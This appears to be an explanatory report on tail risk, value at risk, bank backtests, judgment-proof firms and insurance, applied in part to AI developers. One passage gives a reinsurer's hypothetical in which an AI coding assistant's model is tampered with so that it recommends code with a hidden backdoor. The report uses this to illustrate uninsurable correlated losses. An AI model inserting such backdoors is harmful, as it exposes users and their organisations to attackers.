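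*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the usual ways of estimating the tail index. The Hill method takes the k largest losses, divides each by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal. The analyst repeats this for different values of k and looks for a range of k over which the estimate is stable. The estimate settles at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but it never settles for AT&T's share price.

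As a rough guide, k should be between 1% and 5% of the observations, so an analyst with 1,000 losses would use at most 50. If the estimated index is 2, the usual 95% margin of error with 50 losses runs from about 1.45 to 2.55. A loss a hundred times the threshold is more than 160 times as likely if the index is at the low end of that range than if it is at the high end.

The method also assumes that the threshold is high enough for the theory to apply, and that the unseen disasters come from the same process as the losses on record. If Danielsson is right about crises, the second assumption fails when it matters most. *Here be dragons* concedes that the assumptions often fail in practice, but calls extreme value theory "the only game in town" for forecasting extreme losses from statistics alone. The paper instead recommends studying how people in the financial system create risk.

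Researchers have applied the same theory to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small set of test queries to forecast the risk of harmful behaviour across far more queries, potentially billions. The method relies on past queries being representative of future ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a prediction method on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each. From 30% of these 7,725 versions, the researchers reliably predicted how likely the rest were to include a query with a high chance of a harmful answer. But they split the versions at random, so almost every original query had paraphrases in both groups. The result shows that the method can handle new wordings, which is much easier than handling new kinds of request. Both papers also forecast how often a model misbehaves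 but do not estimate how much damage would follow.

### When the average loss is infinite

The tail index also determines how much expected shortfall adds to VaR. For a Pareto distribution, VaR at confidence level u is θ(1 − u)<sup>−1/a</sup>. Averaging this over all levels from α to 100% gives, for a above 1:

ES<sub>α</sub> = a / (a − 1) × VaR<sub>α</sub>

| Tail index | Expected shortfall as a multiple of VaR |
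|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 or below | No finite value |

For a normal distribution, the multiple at 99% is about 1.15. The Pareto multiple is the same at every confidence level, so a more extreme percentile doesn't bring VaR any closer to the average loss beyond it.

An average loss can be infinite. Suppose a company loses $1 million once every 10 years, $10 million once every 100 years, $100 million once every 1,000 years, and so on without end. Each size of loss adds $100,000 a year to the long-run average, so the total has no limit. If the larger losses were slightly more frequent, each size would add more than the one before.

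The company's records would look reassuring, because any finite list of losses has a finite average. Preventing the $1 million and $10 million losses would eliminate 99% of the incidents but leave the true average infinite. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* adds that fixing problems as they occur can make matters worse, because medium-sized losses serve as warnings. Some readers replied that preventing small fires reveals nothing about unrelated disasters such as volcanic eruptions. This objection is fair, since a medium-sized loss is a warning only if it has something in common with the large one.

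Estimates of 1 or below are common outside financial markets. Chen and Wang collected these examples:

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Some wind catastrophes | About 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Researchers also cite tail indices below 1, which imply an infinite average, for deaths in pandemics and major earthquakes. Returns on financial assets usually have a finite average, which helps explain why expected shortfall works for a trading portfolio but may not work for a catastrophe.

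The estimates are less certain than they look in the table. Six of the eight lines of business behind the bank figures had an index below 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant in only two. The data are therefore often insufficient to tell whether the average is finite.

In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) examined what an infinite average loss means for a bank. Regulators at the time let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to set aside for operational losses, such as those from fraud or system failures. If the average loss is infinite, expected shortfall is infinite too, and VaR tends to be enormous at the very high confidence levels that regulators required. If even one line of business has an infinite average loss, so does the whole bank.

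One objection to infinite-mean models is that no real loss is infinite. In *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) note that a bank can't lose more than its entire value, and they show how to use that limit to calculate a finite expected shortfall. Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that imposing a limit can give unstable or misleading answers.

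For the heaviest tails, the average loss depends on the maximum possible loss. For a Pareto loss of at least $1 million with a tail index of 0.7, the average is about $24 million if the loss is capped at $1 billion and about $208 million if it is capped at $1 trillion. With an index of 3, the average is $1.5 million under either cap. A company's maximum loss is much smaller than the public's. Cirillo and Taleb's limit is reasonable for a bank that wants to know its own risk, but it leaves out whatever the disaster costs everyone else after the bank has failed.

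Economists have had the same difficulty weighing the costs and benefits of climate policy. Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns an infinite expected cost in that setting.

### When pooling increases risk

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that sharing losses, which usually reduces a company's risk, increases it when the losses are independent and follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or below. A company that swaps its own loss for an equal share of several such losses becomes more likely to lose more than any given amount above the minimum.

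Suppose two companies agree to split their losses equally. Each then pays half of its own loss and half of the other's. A single extreme loss must now be twice as big to cost a company as much as before, but either company could suffer it.

- With a tail index of 2, a loss twice as large is four times less likely. Two chances of it add up to half the original probability, so sharing helps.
- With a tail index of 0.5, a loss twice as large is only 1.41 times less likely. Two chances of it add up to 1.41 times the original probability. If each company had a 1% chance of losing more than $10 billion on its own, each now has a 1.41% chance.

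Spreading money across two bonds also raised VaR, but it had a benefit that VaR did not reflect. Sharing these Pareto losses has no such benefit, so VaR correctly rises at every confidence level.

The theorem has narrow conditions, and nothing like it holds for losses with a finite average. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that for Pareto losses with an infinite average, more diversified portfolios are worse than less diversified ones. It also extends the result to Pareto losses with an upper bound, so the fact that money is finite doesn't by itself remove the problem. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes how other researchers have extended the result to losses that don't all follow the same distribution.

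### The chance that the model is wrong

Some risk assessments calculate a probability from scientific theory instead of loss records, and the result can be extremely small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, cited a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> at a conference that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster.

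Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. To find the overall probability, one also has to allow for a mistake. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

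One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though many were only rounding or copying errors.

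Even when the stakes are high, experts can leave something important out of a model. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

If a risk estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. A flaw in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher.

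Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest part to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk would be only about two in a billion. Their formula shows that a very low figure needs a second argument, about what would happen if the first one failed, but it doesn't show that colliders are dangerous.

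The collider's safety analysis did offer something like this. It argued that black holes would decay, and that any stable ones would keep their electric charge. Charged black holes made by a collider would be no more dangerous than those made by cosmic rays, which the Earth has survived. If black holes were instead stable and uncharged, dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail.

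Kay (2015) writes in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* that extreme outcomes are much more often "off-model" events, which the model doesn't account for, than very small probabilities coming true. After the 1987 crash, the sensible conclusion was that the normal distribution was wrong, not that investors had lived through a day with odds of one in 10<sup>90</sup>. A bank that reports a VaR at 99.99% is relying on a probability of one in 10,000, and few models are reliable enough to support that.

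### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. The reinsurer Gen Re applied the distinction to AI and cyber insurance in August 2026, with an example adapted from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 20 marbles, exactly one of them amber, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and an insurer could price a bet on it. A second urn also holds 20 marbles, but nobody knows how many are amber.

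Gen Re describes a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, which bring in $150 million a year. About 2% of its customers have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so it expects to pay out $50 million a year. These ordinary incidents are like the first urn, because the insurer can estimate their odds from years of its own claims.

Suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with its underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in for attackers. No insurer has a record of such an event, so the insurer can't calculate an expected loss, but it can calculate a maximum without knowing the probability. Each policy pays at most $2 million, so the total is at most $8 billion. If the contracts limited claims from a shared software source to $100,000 each, the maximum would be $400 million.

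Lowering the limit on what it pays is a sound way for an insurer to protect itself without knowing the odds of an attack. But the attack would do just as much damage under the lower limit.

Better data may help with ordinary incidents. Martin Eling's *Understanding AI risk* (2026) examines four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Reported cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database.

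Eling warns against reading these figures as estimates of insurance losses, since they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting and database coverage. He considers some AI risks insurable, such as operational errors with clear causes and limited losses. Failures that hit many organisations at once, and extreme scenarios with little historical data, are much harder to insure.

An analyst can learn little about extreme losses from a count of incidents alone. To estimate a probability, they would also need to know how many systems were in use and for how long. To estimate a tail index, they would need the size of each loss, and the process producing the losses would have to be stable enough for new cases to resemble old ones. Rapid growth in the use of AI makes that stability doubtful.

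### Using rough probabilities anyway

Many decision theorists think it can be reasonable to put a number on an unprecedented disaster, though Knight's distinction can seem to rule this out. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single event even if nothing like it has happened before. Someone who must bet on the second urn will accept some odds and refuse others, and those choices show roughly how likely they think they are to win.

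*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a practical case for this view, using the example of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large set of trials to draw on. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and people have to get them from expert judgement. When doing nothing is one of the options, waiting for better numbers is also a decision and can be the wrong one.

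Refusing to estimate can also amount to choosing zero, since a disaster that the analyst leaves out adds nothing to expected shortfall.

Ord and colleagues answer the common worry that this reasoning lets anyone block anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome. They argue that if an act has no plausible way of causing a disaster, such as dropping a pencil, refraining is just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people have proposed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

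In *Blame the models*, Danielsson observes that people often seem to care more about having a number for risk than about having the right one. A guess at the odds of an unprecedented disaster can look like a measurement once it appears in a table beside a bank's VaR, even though nobody can backtest it. Structured polling of experts and models of particular scenarios can make such guesses more careful, but can't turn them into observed frequencies.

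For many decisions, though, a rough range is enough. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and would prevent project B's disaster. Judged by average losses alone, it is worth the money if the yearly probability is above 0.1%. If experts' estimates run from 0.2% to 2%, they differ by a factor of ten, but all the experts should still recommend the precaution. If the estimates run from 0.04% to 0.4%, the disagreement affects the decision, and the company has a good reason to pay for more research.

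## How value at risk performed at banks and changed their behaviour

Since the late 1990s, regulators have made banks check every trading day how their VaR compared with the gains or losses that followed. Estimates of the risk of an unprecedented disaster can't be checked this way, because there are no past cases to compare them with. The banks' comparisons test VaR in the setting that suits it best, where data are plentiful and the bank itself bears the losses.

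### What a backtest counts

In a backtest, a breach is a day when a bank loses more than the VaR it calculated the evening before. A correct one-day 99% VaR should produce two or three breaches a year. The Swiss bank UBS leaves fees, commissions and trading during the day out of its results when it counts breaches (UBS 2009).

Under the rules that followed the 1996 Basle agreement, a bank failed the test if it had more than four breaches in 250 days, and it might then have to hold more capital. If breaches are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of failing in any given year through bad luck, while a model with breaches on 2% of days, twice as many as it should have, has about a 44% chance of passing.

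Regulatory backtests detect only VaR estimates that are too low. A bank whose VaR is far too high will always pass, although it will hold more capital than it needs.

### Fourteen of sixteen breaches in three months

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O’Brien, 2001) was the first study of the VaR figures that banks actually used. It covered the daily trading results and 99% VaRs of six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Berkowitz and O’Brien divided each bank's figures by the standard deviation of its daily results to keep the banks anonymous.

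The six banks had 16 breaches in total, when correct models would have produced about 36. Fourteen of the 16 came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed.

| Period | Trading days, all six banks | Breaches expected | Breaches observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 1998 | 385 | About 4 | 14 |
| All other days | 3,255 | About 33 | 2 |

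The breaches were also large. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss at least one standard deviation beyond the 99% VaR is only 0.04%. At one bank, the three breaches exceeded the VaR by an average of 5.8 standard deviations. Its largest daily loss was about ten times its average VaR for those months.

Berkowitz and O'Brien traced the banks' cautious VaRs on ordinary days to several causes. The banks' trading results included fee income, which is usually positive, but their VaRs did not. Some banks calculated a separate VaR for each type of position and added them up, which assumes that all the types do badly at once. The one-sided test also gave banks a reason to set their VaRs high. The banks with the least modelling experience had the most cautious VaRs.

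None of this helped much when markets became volatile. The banks' VaRs during the three bad months were between 20% lower and 30% higher than in the three months before. The researchers also built a simple model that used only a bank's past trading results, not its positions, and gave extra weight to recent swings. At four of the five banks that had breaches, the VaR from this model rose by 80% to 250%. Over the whole period, the simple model's VaR was lower on average than the banks' own, yet its breaches were no larger in total. The banks' VaRs were slow to respond partly because regulation required them to reflect at least a year of market data, so a few volatile weeks could change them only a little.

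### The same pattern in 2007 and 2008

O'Brien repeated the exercise with Szerszen after the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014) used daily data from five large American banks, starting in the early 2000s for most of them. They dated the crisis from June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to fail.

Before that month, most of the banks had almost no breaches, and their VaRs were roughly twice as high as they needed to be. Afterwards, three banks had breaches on 2.7% to 4% of days, a fourth on 5%, and a fifth on 10%, which is equivalent to 25 trading days a year. At the two worst banks, the average VaR was at most 30% of what a correct 99% VaR would have been.

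Over the two periods together, the breach rates of four of the five banks were not significantly different from 1%, because years with too few breaches offset months with far too many. A supervisor who checked only the long-run count would have found little wrong with those four banks' models, even though nearly all their breaches came in the crisis.

The five banks estimated their VaRs from one to five years of market data, about three on average, so quiet years outweighed the crisis for a long time. Their average VaR rose only slowly until late 2008. Expected shortfall, which regulators later adopted in response, would not have solved this problem. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it from the banks' past trading results. Before the crisis, their estimates were reasonably close to the average loss in a breach, but during the crisis they were too low.

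UBS reported 25 breaches in the fourth quarter of 2008, about as many as a correct model would produce in ten years. It reported two in the next quarter and credited the improvement to a better model and to newer data, which now included the losses that the earlier VaR should have predicted.

Those 25 breaches probably leave out the bank's most damaging positions. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reported that earlier in 2008 UBS had removed its US mortgage exposures from its daily VaR because it considered the measure inadequate for assets that were so hard to sell. That view of VaR was sensible, but removing the exposures meant that the published one-day figure, which averaged 141 million Swiss francs in the fourth quarter, no longer covered them. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* reported that the bank lost 20.9 billion francs that year, mainly on American real estate.

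Breaches multiplied again in March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets. Under the rules, extra breaches raised a multiplier in a bank's capital requirement just as the bank was losing money. In April the European Central Bank offset this by temporarily lowering a separate, discretionary multiplier. The relief was defensible, since banks short of capital tend to cut their lending. But it also reduced the penalty for poor models when markets were turbulent enough to expose them.

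### What a limit on VaR does to an investor's choices

Banks use VaR as a limit as well as a forecast. They tell a trading desk that its VaR may not exceed a certain sum, which gives traders a reason to rearrange their risks. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out mathematically how an investor would respond to such a limit.

The investor in their model can shift money between different states of the market, for example by paying today for a sum that arrives only if prices crash. Money is most valuable when everyone is short of it, so this kind of protection becomes more expensive, relative to its probability, as the crash it covers gets worse. Suppose the investor must now keep losses below a stated sum with 99% probability. The reasoning then goes as follows:

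1. Wealth has to stay above a floor in 99% of outcomes. The investor can choose which 1% to leave unprotected.
2. The cheapest choice is to leave out the outcomes in which protection costs the most for its probability. Those are the worst ones.
3. Protecting the moderately bad outcomes costs money, which the investor has to take from everything else, including whatever would have been left in the worst outcomes.
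4. The investor therefore loses more in the worst outcomes than someone with no limit at all.

In a hypothetical example, an investor has $100 million and logarithmic utility, which means that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally at any level of wealth. Interest rates are zero, and the market has three possible outcomes. The investor must keep the 99% VaR at or below $20 million.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost today of $1 in that outcome | Final wealth without a limit | Final wealth with the limit |
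|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 84% | 56 cents | $150 million | $120 million |
| Moderately bad | 15% | 40 cents | $37.5 million | $80 million |
| Worst | 1% | 4 cents | $25 million | $20 million |

Protection against the worst outcome is more expensive, relative to its chance of paying out, than protection against the moderately bad outcome. It costs only 4 cents but pays out just 1% of the time, which is 4 cents per percentage point of probability, compared with about 2.7 cents for the moderately bad outcome.

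To meet the limit, the investor raises wealth in the moderately bad outcome from $37.5 million to $80 million. This costs $17 million today, which the investor funds by cutting wealth in the other two outcomes by a fifth. The 99% VaR falls from $62.5 million to $20 million, but the loss in the worst outcome rises from $75 million to $80 million.

The limit makes the investor much safer in an outcome with a 15% chance. Whether that is worth a deeper loss in the worst outcome depends on the limit's purpose. If it is meant to prevent ruin, it has made things slightly worse. Basak and Shapiro suggested limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability, which removes the incentive to leave the worst outcomes unprotected.

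Basak and Shapiro proved their result for a model, but real trading desks also face stress tests, caps on particular positions and questions from managers. The model also led Basak and Shapiro to expect, as several later theorists did, that VaR limits would make crises worse because many institutions would cut their risks at the same time. The data only weakly support this prediction. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs rose together in the crisis, but the rise took months, and they doubted that such a slow change could cause the strong effects the theorists had predicted.

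### Small premiums and rare heavy losses

A trader can take risks that a VaR limit won't capture by selling insurance against rare events, without using Basak and Shapiro's mathematics.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a desk sells protection against a crash that has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Each contract earns $5 million in a year without a crash and loses $1.2 billion in a year with one, so the desk loses an average of about $1 million a year per contract. Yet each contract has a one-year 99% VaR of minus $5 million, which is a gain, so every contract the desk adds lowers its total VaR. A VaR limit would therefore never stop the desk from selling more. The desk also has a 95% chance of going ten years without a crash, in which case it would have made a profit every year.

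UBS packaged mortgages and other debts into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. The top slice, called super senior, was the last to lose money if borrowers stopped paying. The market considered it virtually free of risk, so it paid very little interest and was hard to sell, and UBS kept many of these slices. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the bank held $50 billion of them just before the crisis and wrote off about $21.7 billion. This was the largest single part of the $42.8 billion that UBS wrote down in 2007 and the first half of 2008.

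The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses, or that risk control staff had looked away. Those who built up the position trusted its top credit rating, the ease of trading in the market and the hedges they had bought. They thought that turning the assets into CDOs and keeping the top slices made the bank safer, because UBS hedged the slices and had not hedged the original assets. In May 2007, managers in the business were still planning an expansion that would need much higher VaR limits.

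This explanation is more worrying than gaming, because better incentives alone would not have fixed the problem. A bank that looks for positions with high returns relative to their measured risk will tend to find those whose risk the measure misses, whether or not anyone intends it.

The stress tests meant to cover such cases didn't help either. The commission judged UBS's scenarios far too optimistic in hindsight. In its report to shareholders, the bank also called its investment bank's dependence on VaR "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

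### The London Whale

A bank that exceeds its VaR limit can reduce its positions or change the model. JPMorgan, which had made VaR famous, changed its model in 2012, as the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. From London, it ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out according to whether companies can repay their debts. Its positions became so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. In January 2012, the portfolio helped push the whole bank's VaR over its limit for four days in a row. JPMorgan temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month it approved a new VaR model for the office. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

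The positions had not become any safer. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet behind the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. With the VaR back under its limit, the traders expanded their positions. The bank went back to the old model in May, and the portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

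Both VaR figures covered a single day and the portfolio took months to unravel, so neither was a forecast of that loss. The old model was useful because it produced a breach while the portfolio was still much smaller. The breach gave the managers a warning and a reason to stop, but they treated it as a fault in the model.

Models do need updating, and UBS's breaches fell after it improved its own. But when a desk that is over its limit proposes a new model that would bring it back under, the managers who review the model have good reason to be suspicious.

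### Is a flawed number worse than none?

In 1997, before any of these losses, the options trader Nassim Taleb debated VaR with another well-known specialist and argued that it did harm. He said that nobody can estimate the odds of rare events from a short run of market data, and that people who have a precise figure take risks they would otherwise avoid. A pilot with a faulty altimeter may fly into the ground because he relies on it instead of looking out of the window, as he would without one. Taleb also expected traders to seek out the risks that VaR missed.

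Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, replied that a rough measure is better than no measure. In his view, much of the benefit of VaR comes from the work of calculating it. To do so, a bank has to collect all its positions in one place, think about what could change their value and set up a risk department that does not answer to the traders.

They disagree partly about statistics, but mainly about whether people who are given a risk figure add it to their other precautions or drop some of those precautions because of it.

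UBS's experience gives Taleb some support, because the bank trusted a sophisticated system in place of a simple safeguard. It set no hard limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007, because it meant to control risk by other means. Such a limit is cruder than VaR but does not depend on estimates of the odds. UBS also lent money to its trading businesses on the same cheap terms whatever they did with it. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission explains that people accepted this because they believed the risk controls were sensitive enough.

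Some evidence also supports Jorion. Before the crisis, the VaRs that O'Brien and Szerszen studied tended to be higher when the next day's gains or losses were large, and this remained true at three of the five banks during the crisis. So the figures were informative even when their level was wrong. UBS's managers did not know the extent of their mortgage exposure until August 2007, which supports Jorion's argument for collecting positions in one place.

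The record is not enough to settle the argument, because no comparable group of large banks traded through these years without VaR. It does suggest that each man was right about a different use. Managers who used VaR as a daily summary learned something about the next day's swings. But for banks that treated it as permission to take more risk, it was most reassuring just before the largest losses, because the quiet years that lowered the figure also made expansion look safe.

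All of this evidence concerns trading losses, so applying it to other catastrophes is an inference, though a fairly safe one for forecasting. A trading desk has about 250 daily results a year, yet its VaR still took months to adjust to a crisis. A yearly estimate for an unprecedented disaster is unlikely to do better.

The lesson about behaviour is less certain outside finance, because few organisations can buy and sell protection against particular outcomes as Basak and Shapiro's investor does. But part of their argument applies even without such a market. A rule that only requires losses to stay below a limit 99% of the time gives an organisation no reason to reduce the losses in the other 1%, since spending money on this will not improve its score.

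## Losses that fall outside the company and the limits of insurance

UBS's shareholders lost money first, but the public then took on a risk that the bank's VaR had never included. In October 2008 the Swiss government put 6 billion francs into the bank, and the Swiss National Bank agreed to take over tens of billions of dollars of its hardest-to-sell assets.

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who did not make the decision that caused it. The textbook case is a factory that empties waste into a river. The owner saves the cost of treating the waste, while people downstream get sick and catch fewer fish.

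Liability law is the traditional way to make companies bear the losses they cause others. If courts made every company pay in full for the harm it caused, a risk measure based on the company's accounts would include that harm. In practice, victims may be unable to prove who harmed them, or the law may not let them claim for their kind of loss. In a catastrophe, the company may also run out of money.

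### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a court awards damages larger than the company's assets and insurance, the victims do not receive the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects behaviour.

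A firm has $50 billion to lose. Each year its work has a 0.5% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm to other people. A precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%.

| Yearly figure | Firm's own losses | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | At most $0.25 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of the precaution | At most $0.2 billion | $4 billion |
| VaR at 99% | $0 | $0 |

If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, it is well worth the money for society but not for the firm. Careful managers who calculated every probability correctly and replaced VaR with expected shortfall could still reject it, because it would cost the firm five times what it saves.

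The firm's figures are upper limits because they assume that the victims sue and win. If the victims had only an even chance of winning, the precaution would be worth $0.1 billion to the firm.

The table also assumes strict liability, meaning that a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives companies with limited assets a somewhat stronger reason to be careful, because taking care removes their liability. If courts required the $1 billion precaution, adopting it would free the firm from its whole expected loss, not just the part that the precaution prevents. The firm would therefore adopt it if it had at least $200 billion to lose, compared with $250 billion under strict liability. With $50 billion, it would refuse under either rule.

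These thresholds are far below $1 trillion, so a company can have a good reason to prevent a disaster even if it could not pay for all the damage. How much it must have at stake depends on the price of the precaution.

Shavell's analysis also explains why such a firm would not choose to insure itself fully. At a fair price, cover for the whole $1 trillion would cost $5 billion a year. Almost all of that would pay for losses that the firm's victims would otherwise bear.

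### Does a trillion-dollar valuation solve the problem?

The leading AI developers have far more than $50 billion to lose. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If an accident like the one above would wipe out a company of that value, the precaution would be worth $6 billion a year to its owners, more than the $4 billion it saves the public. On these figures, the shareholders' own interest would be enough to justify the precaution.

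This is a serious argument against treating the largest developers as judgment-proof when considering their incentives. It gives less assurance that victims would be paid, because they cannot collect a market valuation and the shares would lose most of their value in the disaster that caused their claims. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims generally rank alongside unpaid suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral.

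The incentive has limits too. A harm of $30 trillion would be twenty times the company's value, the same ratio as in the first example. Competition can also reduce what a company thinks it has to lose. If managers expect to go out of business unless they release a product first, the prospect of bankruptcy after an accident gives them little extra reason for caution. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds this kind of race for market share among AI developers. He also points out that a serious accident at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, so rivals would bear part of even the commercial loss.

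Some companies change their legal duties instead. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. This allows managers to choose a precaution that costs shareholders money. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so people outside the company cannot.

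### Measures of harm to the financial system

After 2008, economists tried to measure the damage that one bank's failure does to others. The two best-known measures are CoVaR, which starts with a bank in distress and estimates the risk to the financial system, and SRISK, which starts with a severe market decline and estimates how much capital a bank would be short.

Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier's *CoVaR*, which they first circulated in 2008 and published in 2016, starts with a bank in trouble and asks how bad things then look for the whole financial system. CoVaR is the system's VaR on the condition that bank i has just suffered a loss equal to its own VaR:

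P(L<sub>system</sub> ≤ CoVaR<sub>α</sub> | L<sub>i</sub> = VaR<sub>α</sub>(L<sub>i</sub>)) = α

ΔCoVaR measures a bank's contribution to the risk of the financial system. It is the difference between the system's value at risk when the bank is in distress and the system's value at risk on an ordinary day, when the bank's result is at its median.

Suppose the system's daily losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 billion and have a correlation of 0.6 with one bank's losses. The system's 99% VaR is $18.6 billion when that bank has an ordinary day and $32.6 billion when the bank's loss equals its VaR, so ΔCoVaR is $14 billion. A second bank with the same VaR but a correlation of 0.1 has a ΔCoVaR of only $2.3 billion, a difference that a supervisor who looked only at each bank's VaR would miss.

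ΔCoVaR measures association, so a bank can score highly because its failure would bring down other banks, or because it holds the same assets as they do and would lose money at the same time.

SRISK starts with a market crash and asks how much new capital a bank would then need. In *SRISK* (2017), Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle define it as follows:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

D is the bank's debt and W is the market value of its shares. The fraction k, often 8%, is the share of assets that a bank should fund with its own capital. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its market value the bank would be expected to lose in the crash. New York University publishes estimates for a crash of 40% over six months.

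A bank with $900 billion of debt and shares worth $100 billion has more capital than it needs on an ordinary day. If its shares lost half their value in a crash, its assets would be worth $950 billion. It would then need $76 billion of capital but have only $50 billion. Its SRISK is the missing $26 billion. Adding up the shortfalls of all the banks gives a rough idea of what a government might have to spend on a rescue.

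Bank supervisors accepted the general argument, and the Basel Committee now requires the world's most important banks to hold extra capital. It sets the amount using indicators such as size and links to other banks rather than CoVaR or SRISK.

Both measures cover the financial system rather than a single bank, but they still include only financial losses. If a company's product killed a million people and bank shares did not move, neither measure would change.

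ΔCoVaR and SRISK would also miss the danger from the hypothetical firm above, even if its accident ruined every bank in the country. The firm's 99% VaR and median loss are both zero, so the two conditions that ΔCoVaR compares are the same and ΔCoVaR is zero. SRISK would depend mainly on the firm's debts. A developer with shares worth $500 billion, debts of $50 billion and an expected fall of 60% in a crash would have $180 billion more capital than the formula requires, whatever its product might do to other people. Analysts also estimate both measures from market prices, and it is difficult to learn about unprecedented disasters from past data.

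### The case for compulsory insurance

Insurance is another way to bring the harm a company does to outsiders into its accounts. An insurer has to pay for the accidents it covers, so it has a reason to charge dangerous customers more or refuse to cover them.

For example, suppose the law requires the firm with $50 billion to buy $100 billion of cover for harm to others. At a fair price, the premium is $500 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The precaution therefore saves the firm $400 million in premiums, plus up to $200 million because its own assets are safer.

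| Compulsory cover | Most the firm would pay each year for the precaution |
|---|---|
| None | $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.6 billion |
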